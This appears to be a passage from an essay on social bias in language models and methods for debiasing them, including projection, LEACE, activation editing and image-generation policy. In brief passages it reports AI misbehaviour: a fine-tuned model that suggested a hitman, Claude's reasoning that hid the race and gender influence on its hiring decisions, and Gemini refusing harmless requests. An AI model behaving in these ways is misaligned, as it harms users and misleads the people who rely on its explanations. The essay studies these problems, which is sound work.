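In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) describes the token count as a measure of effort. He thinks it reveals something that the final answers don't, since two models could reach the same answer by very different routes. But on the behavior view, extra effort does no harm by itself. If a model takes 400 tokens to sort one list correctly and 300 to sort the other, the groups fare equally well, and the only difference is the extra time and electricity. The pattern would matter if the extra effort sometimes failed, for example when a company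 set a low limit on how much the model could write before answering. Token counts alone can't show how often this happens.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, looked at the answers instead. They used Bai's word-pairing test for 15 stereotypes, 50 times per stereotype, with and without reasoning. The average scores were as follows, where 1 is a complete match with the stereotype and 0 means no bias:

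| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning reduced Claude's score by about 69%, but the small changes for Gemini and Llama could easily be due to chance. The first row is harder to interpret because it compares two OpenAI models, which may differ in more than whether they reason. Llama has no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

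The largest change was for the stereotype that links Black people with guilt. There was almost no change for skin tone, perhaps because words like "dark" and "light" have positive and negative meanings that have nothing to do with people.

Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning weakens every association by repeating the test with words such as "cause" and "restore". Models rate both words as about equally neutral when asked, but "cause" tends to appear near words like "damage" and "restore" near words like "health". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations in any of the models. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that developers have trained into the models, and developers presumably haven't trained models to avoid bias against words like "cause".

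The two studies of reasoning are compatible. A model may need more steps to go against a stereotype and still produce an unstereotyped answer. Devine's less prejudiced students similarly rejected stereotypes that came to mind automatically. But Apsel and Jones tested word pairs, not decisions about people, and they accept that reasoning models may do better only on this test while the bias appears elsewhere. If so, a lower score would make the models look fairer without making anyone better off.

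### The argument from risk

Developers of a general-purpose model don't know everything that people will do with it. The same model might write a bedtime story and compare applicants for an apartment, and an association that has no effect on the story may affect the comparison. People who make this argument can accept that the association has harmed no one so far, but they object to keeping it because it could.

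Resnik writes that harmful biases "can emerge unpredictably" in models' behavior. He says trying to reduce them is like squeezing a balloon, which pushes the air somewhere else. He also cites a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious computer code. The models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and one suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The experiment shows that changing a model for one purpose can alter its behavior elsewhere, though it wasn't about group associations. The dialect results are more directly relevant. The top adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for African Americans were all positive when the researchers asked directly, but all negative when only the dialect suggested the writer's race.

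This is a serious objection to the practical claim, though not to the strong one. If an association is dangerous because of what it might lead a model to do, any harm would still come through the model's behavior. The model on the encrypted drive poses no such danger as long as nobody can run it.

Anyone who argues from risk also has to explain how to find the dangerous associations. If short tests can't predict which model will write the fairest bedtime stories, they probably can't predict which will be fairest in a use nobody has thought of. Bai and colleagues more modestly propose using word associations as a first sign of where to look, then testing the decisions themselves, since nobody can list every decision a model might make. This approach doesn't require every association to be dangerous.

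Unknown future uses are also a reason to be careful about removing associations, because some may require knowledge of stereotypes. Bai and colleagues warn that a model with no bias on their test might be unable to detect stereotypes. The argument from risk therefore supports some protection against harmful uses, but doesn't by itself show that removing the association is the right protection.

The importance of the risk depends partly on scale. Suppose an association changes one rental decision in 1,000. A landlord with 20 applicants would probably never notice. If landlords used the same model for 10 million applications, the association would change 10,000 decisions, and if all the changes favored the same group, the harm could be considerable.

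Nobody knows whether effects in the real world are close to this size. The experiments in this section used invented candidates, hypothetical trials and writing tasks that researchers devised. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the details of their tasks are artificial, and Lum and colleagues say there is very little evidence about how well standard bias tests predict actual harm. Amazon's recruiting program is a real case, but it was not a general-purpose language model.

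Field evidence is too scarce to support confident claims about the amount of harm, whether large or negligible. The shortage doesn't show that the harm is rare, because a rejected applicant usually can't find out whether a model compared her with someone else, let alone what it would have done if she had been a man. Rozado points out that AI systems can break fairness rules in ways that are hard to detect, and that institutions could use them as cover for discrimination.

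Researchers could get better evidence by repeating Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment with employers that use language models to screen applicants, this time varying the order in which the matching résumés arrive. This would measure a harm that affects people. Employers would also have to reveal what the model had recommended before a person made the final choice, so that researchers could tell whether the model was responsible.

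## What debiasing should change: representations, depictions or decisions

Suppose an experiment like that found that an employer's model recommended women less often than men with the same résumés. People could try to fix this in at least four ways. The developers could remove the association between men and certain jobs from the model. They could leave it in but keep it from influencing how the model assesses an applicant. They could change how the model describes women, for example in the summaries it writes for recruiters. Or the employer could change who gets an interview, whatever the model recommends.

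| What changes | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| The stored association | "Engineer" no longer lies closer to "he" than to "she" | Neither an association test nor a program trained to guess gender finds anything |
| Its use in an inference | The model ignores an applicant's sex when it predicts her performance | Changing the sex on a résumé leaves the prediction the same |
| The portrayal | The model describes female engineers as it describes male ones | People stop seeing demeaning or misleading pictures of a group |
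| The distribution of benefits | Equally qualified women and men are equally likely to get an interview | The selection rates match |

Someone who worries mainly about representational harm would try to change how the model portrays groups, and could call the repair a success even if nobody's chances of getting a job improved. Anyone who thinks the association itself is harmful would also want to remove it from the model. Someone who worries mainly about allocative harm would try to change how benefits are distributed, and would judge the repair by who got the jobs and loans. They would care about the model's inferences because those affect the distribution.

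Debiasing a model's representations, depictions or decisions doesn't guarantee that the other two will improve. A bank could approve equally creditworthy women and men at the same rate while its chatbot made jokes about women and money. It could also have a courteous chatbot and turn down most women who applied. Association scores predict behavior poorly, so a better score may not change the jokes or the loan decisions.

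### Removing the gender direction from word vectors

The earliest well-known method changes the stored association. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word vectors trained on Google News. They wanted "receptionist" to lose its link with women but "queen" to keep it, since a queen is female by definition, so they separated gender-specific words such as "queen" and "brother" from words that ought to be neutral.

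They then looked for a direction in the vector space that represents gender. They took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because words have other uses ("man the station"), but a single direction accounted for most of their variation. If g is that direction, with length 1, and w is the vector of a neutral word, the debiased vector is

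$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

The product w · g measures how far the word's vector points along the gender direction. The formula subtracts the component in that direction and rescales the rest to length 1.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, "she" was at (1, 0), "he" at (0, 1) and "nurse" at (0.96, 0.28). The direction from "he" to "she", scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71). "Nurse" has a component of 0.48 in this direction, so the formula subtracts (0.34, −0.34) and leaves (0.62, 0.62), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. "Nurse" now has a cosine of 0.71 with both pronouns, so its gender score falls from 0.68 to 0.

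"Engineer", which started at (0.28, 0.96), ends up at the same point as "nurse". With two numbers per word, removing one direction leaves nothing to distinguish the two words. Real vectors have 300 numbers, so removing one direction leaves 299.

A further step, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call equalizing, adjusts gendered pairs so that every neutral word is equally close to both members. For example, "babysit" becomes as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". But equalizing also removes other differences between the two words. People say "to grandfather a regulation" but not "to grandmother" one, and this difference is harder to detect from equalized vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a milder version that lets an engineer choose how much of the original vectors to keep.

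They measured the remaining bias by how far the neutral words still pointed along g. Before debiasing, the average absolute value for 327 occupations was 0.08. Afterward it has to be zero, because the formula subtracts each word's component along g.

### What the projection leaves behind

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to each other. In the original vectors, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". They pointed out that other pairs of words are similar for good reasons unrelated to gender. "Mathematician" and "geometry" are both associated with men, but they would be similar even if neither were.

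Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of this indirect association survived. A toy example with three numbers per word shows why much of it would survive. Suppose the first number represents gender, and "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" at (0.6, 0.77, 0.22) and "engineer" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Setting the gender number to zero and rescaling each vector to its original length moves "nurse" to (0, 1, 0), "receptionist" to (0, 0.96, 0.28) and "engineer" to (0, 0, 1). The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" hardly changes, from 0.97 to 0.96, while "nurse" and "engineer" are still far apart. A program can no longer detect the gender association by comparing "nurse" with "she", but it can still find which words are close to "nurse".

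Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most toward women before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most toward men, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters by their debiased vectors. The clusters matched the original gender lean of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about half for random clusters. The figure was 85.6% for vectors from a second method, which gathers gender information into one number during training so that engineers can drop it.

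Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 gendered words, and it correctly predicted the gender of 88.88% of 4,000 others. They concluded that debiasing had mostly hidden the association. They worried that a program could learn from biased hiring records to prefer résumé words that all lean male, without ever using a gendered pronoun. This concerned them more than the distance between "nurse" and "she".

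This is strong evidence that gender is still recoverable, but some of the grouping may have little to do with stereotypes. The words that leaned most toward women included "breastfeeding", "mums" and "bra". Words about babies would be close together even in a society without gender stereotypes, so an engineer who broke up every such group would remove the subject matter along with the bias.

### What linear erasure guarantees

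Later methods of concept erasure come with a proof. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) define erasure as successful when no linear classifier can predict a person's group better than making the same guess for everyone. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. They prove that erasure succeeds in this sense if, and only if, every group has the same average vector.

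One half of the proof is easy to follow. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so if women and men have the same average vector, the average output is the same for both. Under the usual penalties for wrong predictions, outputs that vary around an average never do better overall than always giving that average, so using the vector doesn't improve the classifier's predictions.

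LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them so they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation. Belrose and colleagues also apply the method to each layer of a language model in turn, because the model could otherwise use the information at a later stage.

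The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. If a model gives every man the number 0, half of the women −1 and the other half 1, both averages are 0, so a linear classifier can't tell men from women. But a program that checks whether the number is 0 would classify everyone correctly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, add that the guarantee strictly holds only for the data engineers used to set up the eraser. They also prove that a correlation can disappear overall but persist within subgroups. Suppose a model has data on 100 nurses, 80 of them women, and 100 plumbers, 20 of them women. After erasure, one of its internal numbers is 0.4 for female nurses, 1.0 for male nurses, −0.6 for female plumbers and 0 for male plumbers. The average is 0.2 for both women and men, so linear erasure has succeeded, but anyone who knows a person is a nurse can tell the person's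 sex from the number.

He and colleagues show that this problem is general. If the attribute is associated with the task, no edit can block linear prediction of the attribute both overall and within each task group without also destroying the linear information about the task. They tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and found this leakage after LEACE. In chest X-rays, they could still detect which patients had a chest tube among those with the same diagnosis. They propose a version of LEACE that works within each task group, and it kept more of the useful information. They didn't test résumés, but an employer usually compares nurses with other nurses, so the comparison within a group is the one that matters in hiring.

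### A hiring example

Removing gender from a hiring model can leave its decisions unchanged. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that all of them could do equally well, and the employer interviews the 80 applicants with the highest scores. The model has learned from past hiring to give everyone 60 points, plus 20 for an unbroken work history and 5 for being a man. Sixty of the men and 20 of the women have an unbroken history, which doesn't predict how well they would do the job. Those 80 applicants get the interviews whether or not the model adds the 5 points for men.

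As a first repair, the engineers remove the model's gender information and give everyone the average 2.5 points for it. They then try LEACE on both gender and work history.

| Applicants | Number | Original score | Gender removed | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, unbroken history | 60 | 85 | 82.5 | 78.5 |
| Women, unbroken history | 20 | 80 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| Men, interrupted history | 40 | 65 | 62.5 | 58.5 |
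| Women, interrupted history | 80 | 60 | 62.5 | 66.5 |

The same 80 people have the highest scores in all three columns. The employer interviews 60% of the men and 20% of the women each time because the scores reflect differences between the two groups' work histories.

As promised, LEACE raises the women's scores for work history and lowers the men's until the average total is 70.5 for both sexes. But interviews go to the applicants with the highest totals, whatever their group's average. If the employer had time for only 20 interviews, all of them would go to men under the original scores and to women under the LEACE scores.

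Now suppose the engineers leave the model alone and the employer adopts a rule to interview the same share of qualified men and women. It interviews the 40 highest-scoring men and the 40 highest-scoring women, choosing at random among tied scores. The gap is gone, although the model still gives men 5 extra points and an association test would find the same link. Someone who worries about allocative harm would call this a success, but someone who thinks the association is harmful in itself would say that nothing important had changed. A recruiter might also still read summaries that make women sound less committed.

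The rule requires the employer to record and use each applicant's sex, which discrimination law may forbid. A lottery among all 200 qualified applicants would avoid this and choose 40 of each sex on average. Both rules look easy because everyone in the example is equally good at the job. If an unbroken history predicted better work, the employer would have to decide how much predicted performance to give up for equal rates, and people would disagree about whether equal rates were fair.

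A rule about interviews can also come too late in the hiring process. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models summarize résumés and rank applicants, two steps that often come before a decision. Changing racial cues meaningfully changed the summaries more often than changing gender cues did. Changing either kind of cue shifted the rankings. But ranking models could be about as sensitive to changes unrelated to race or gender, so part of the unfairness may come from general instability, which erasing gender wouldn't fix. If a model picks 50 résumés out of 5,000 for a recruiter to read, an employer that wants equal selection rates has to apply its rule to all 5,000.

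### Editing race and gender while a model decides

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried to stop language models from using race and gender in hiring decisions. They gave the models real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or White applicant, or from a woman or a man. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

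With short prompts, the warnings worked, and the models recommended interviews for each group at nearly the same rate. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Having these models reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

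The gaps consistently favored Black over White applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal these gaps. In 63 cases where changing the applicant's group changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

They then edited the internal vectors of four open models. At each layer, they found the average vector for each of two groups and took the difference as the direction for race or gender. They rescaled this direction so that a few unusually variable numbers wouldn't dominate it. If u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it, the edit turns a vector v into

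$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

For example, if one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, the midpoint is 2. A vector with a value of 2.9 and another with a value of 1.2 are both set to 2, and nothing else about them changes. The method resembles Bolukbasi's projection, except that it sets the value to the midpoint instead of zero. Setting it to zero damaged some of the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

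After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models lost little:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The method edits representations, but it is meant to change how a model uses an association in a particular inference. Karvonen and Marks say they weren't trying to remove every association, and that an edited model might still link "nurse" with caregiving. They judged success by the interview recommendations.

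The test can't show that the edit would equalize hiring among real applicants. Both versions of each résumé listed the same experience, so differences in work history couldn't produce a hiring gap as they did in the example. Karvonen and Marks partly addressed this problem by removing the names and adding membership in an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favored applicants from the Black colleges, and the same edit reduced that gap too. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. The edit would have nothing to remove from a model that valued an unbroken work history without inferring anything about sex from it.

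### When a model fails to register race

In a second experiment, making a model *more* aware of race reduced its bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared two versions of Llama 3 70B: a base version trained only to predict text, and an aligned version trained further to make its answers helpful and harmless.

They wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. An explicit prompt asked how far the model agreed that, for instance, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". An implicit prompt asked it to pair the words itself. The table shows how often the answers linked "black" with negative traits, guilt or weapons:

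| Kind of prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment had made the model much better at rejecting the stereotype and much more likely to reproduce it.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model represented "black" and "white" as colors, so its training against racism had no effect. To test this in the smaller 8B versions of Llama 3, they copied the internal vectors for "black" and "white" from a pairing prompt into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or color. "Color" became the more likely answer with vectors from the aligned model, while the two answers were about equally likely with vectors from the base model.

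Sun and colleagues then pushed the aligned 8B model to read "black" and "white" as referring to race. Replacing its vectors with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training it on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced them to 42.4%, somewhat below an even split. Training only the early layers worked as well and did less damage. In a separate bias test, the model failed to give a clear answer to 3.7% of the questions after this training, compared with 17.4% when they trained only the late layers.

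The ambiguity of "black" makes the result harder to interpret. When the prompt said that the words were colors, the aligned 70B model gave biased pairings at almost the same rate, 93.6%. A defender could say that these pairings came from expressions like "black mood" and had nothing to do with people. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if a reader could plausibly take it to be about race. That standard makes sense for judging a portrayal, but answers that meet it are less convincing as evidence of how the model treats Black people. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure for the aligned model was 38.5%, so it more often gave the negative words to the White names. They tested only Llama 3 models and warn that strengthening racial associations could have side effects elsewhere.

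Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding some. The results are compatible because the bias probably arose differently. In the résumés, names and colleges revealed race, which influenced the recommendation, so hiding it helped. In the word pairs, the model didn't need to register race to link "black" with bad things, and registering race seems to have prompted it to hold back. These experiments don't show how the résumé edit would affect the word pairs, but if Sun and colleagues are right about the cause, it might increase the bias there.

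### Compensating for an association instead of deleting it

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues criticized the debiasing of word vectors within weeks of Bolukbasi's paper. They argued in 2016 that engineers can't entirely remove prejudice from a system that learns from human culture, and that the prejudice "must be compensated for". In their view, if an AI system first perceives the world and then acts, editing its vectors distorts its perception when the problem is in how it acts. They called such editing "fairness through blindness".

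One of their reasons is that the same association can be harmful in one task and necessary in another. A program that assesses job applicants shouldn't use occupational stereotypes, but a program that reads old job advertisements to work out whether men or women held the jobs needs them. They also doubted that anyone could write a permanent list of what to delete, because ideas about prejudice change. In their vectors, as in people's minds, mental illness had less favorable associations than physical illness, and they asked who should decide whether that was a prejudice to correct.

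They compared the alternative to raising a child. Children pick up associations from the language around them, but adults also tell them that prejudice is bad and that women no longer have to stay at home. An AI system might similarly need explicit rules that could override the associations it had absorbed. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues admitted that they had no algorithm for this and recommended a long research program. They suggested that, in the meantime, developers choose training text with as little prejudice as possible.

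The experiments of 2025 give good reasons not to rely on compensation. A correction has to work every time the association could affect an answer, so the model has to detect each occasion. The aligned Llama model apparently missed one when the prompt used "black" without mentioning race, and the models in Hofmann's experiments apparently missed one when only dialect suggested the writer's race. Instructions that had worked in a short hiring prompt stopped working when the prompt also described the company, and an employer could not have noticed this failure by reading the models' explanations. A correction can also be too strong, and the preference for Black and female applicants might be an example, though Karvonen and Marks didn't establish its cause. Deleting the association completely would avoid these problems, because the model would no longer have it to misuse.

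But none of the methods here completely deletes an association, and removing one can make a model work worse for some other group, as Cabello and colleagues showed with their four regions. The résumé edit is arguably a form of compensation too, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and corrects the vectors each time the model makes a decision. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wanted a similar correction, but made by a rule in words instead of arithmetic. The failures are therefore evidence mainly against corrections that depend on the model detecting a problem. An employer that interviews equal shares of qualified men and women is also compensating, and its rule works whether or not the model detects anyone's sex.

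### Pictures of nurses and soldiers

A model asked for a picture of a nurse could follow the actual shares of women and men among nurses, show women and men equally often, or look for guidance in the rest of the request. Selection rates can't be used to choose among these options because no one is being considered for a job.

Matching population shares is hard when each user sees only a few pictures. A program that drew nurses as women 87.3% of the time, to match the American workforce, would be accurate over thousands of requests. But if it made four pictures per request, about 58% of users would see only women (0.873⁴ ≈ 0.58), and from those pictures they could not tell it from a program that never drew a male nurse.

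Showing two women and two men would remind every user that men can be nurses. It would also suggest that men hold half of nursing jobs, which is false in the United States. Someone who wants pictures to weaken stereotypes may accept that inaccuracy, and the image-search experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues gives some evidence that pictures influence how people associate jobs with gender. Someone who wants pictures to inform people about the workforce would object. Both are concerned about representational harm, so we can't use that concern to decide between the two policies.

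In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got images that included Black and Asian people in uniform. Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people within days. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

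Gemini's developers had changed how it portrayed people, and their aim was reasonable for many requests. Someone who asks for a person walking a dog probably has no particular race in mind, and a program that always drew a White man would leave most people out. But a request for German soldiers in 1943 specifies a country and a date, which limit who could plausibly appear. Ignoring those limits was a failure of difference awareness, and would have been even if each soldier had looked dignified. It also gave users a misleading picture of who served a racist regime.

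A request for a picture of a named historical figure is simpler. George Washington was a White man, and neither the population of Virginia nor a wish for balance changes what he looked like. But if a user asks for a Black actor playing Washington on stage, a picture of a White man would be a mistake.

Context settles many requests about nurses too. A hospital that wants to recruit men needs a man on its poster, and a novelist who asks for the nurses in a particular ward of 1916 wants people who could have worked there. If a user says only "a nurse", the program could offer a woman and a man and let the user choose, as Wang and colleagues suggest for Turkish pronouns. Offering both wouldn't imply that half of all nurses are men. But this wouldn't help an automated service that needs one picture for each of 10,000 web pages, and whoever runs it would have to pick a policy.
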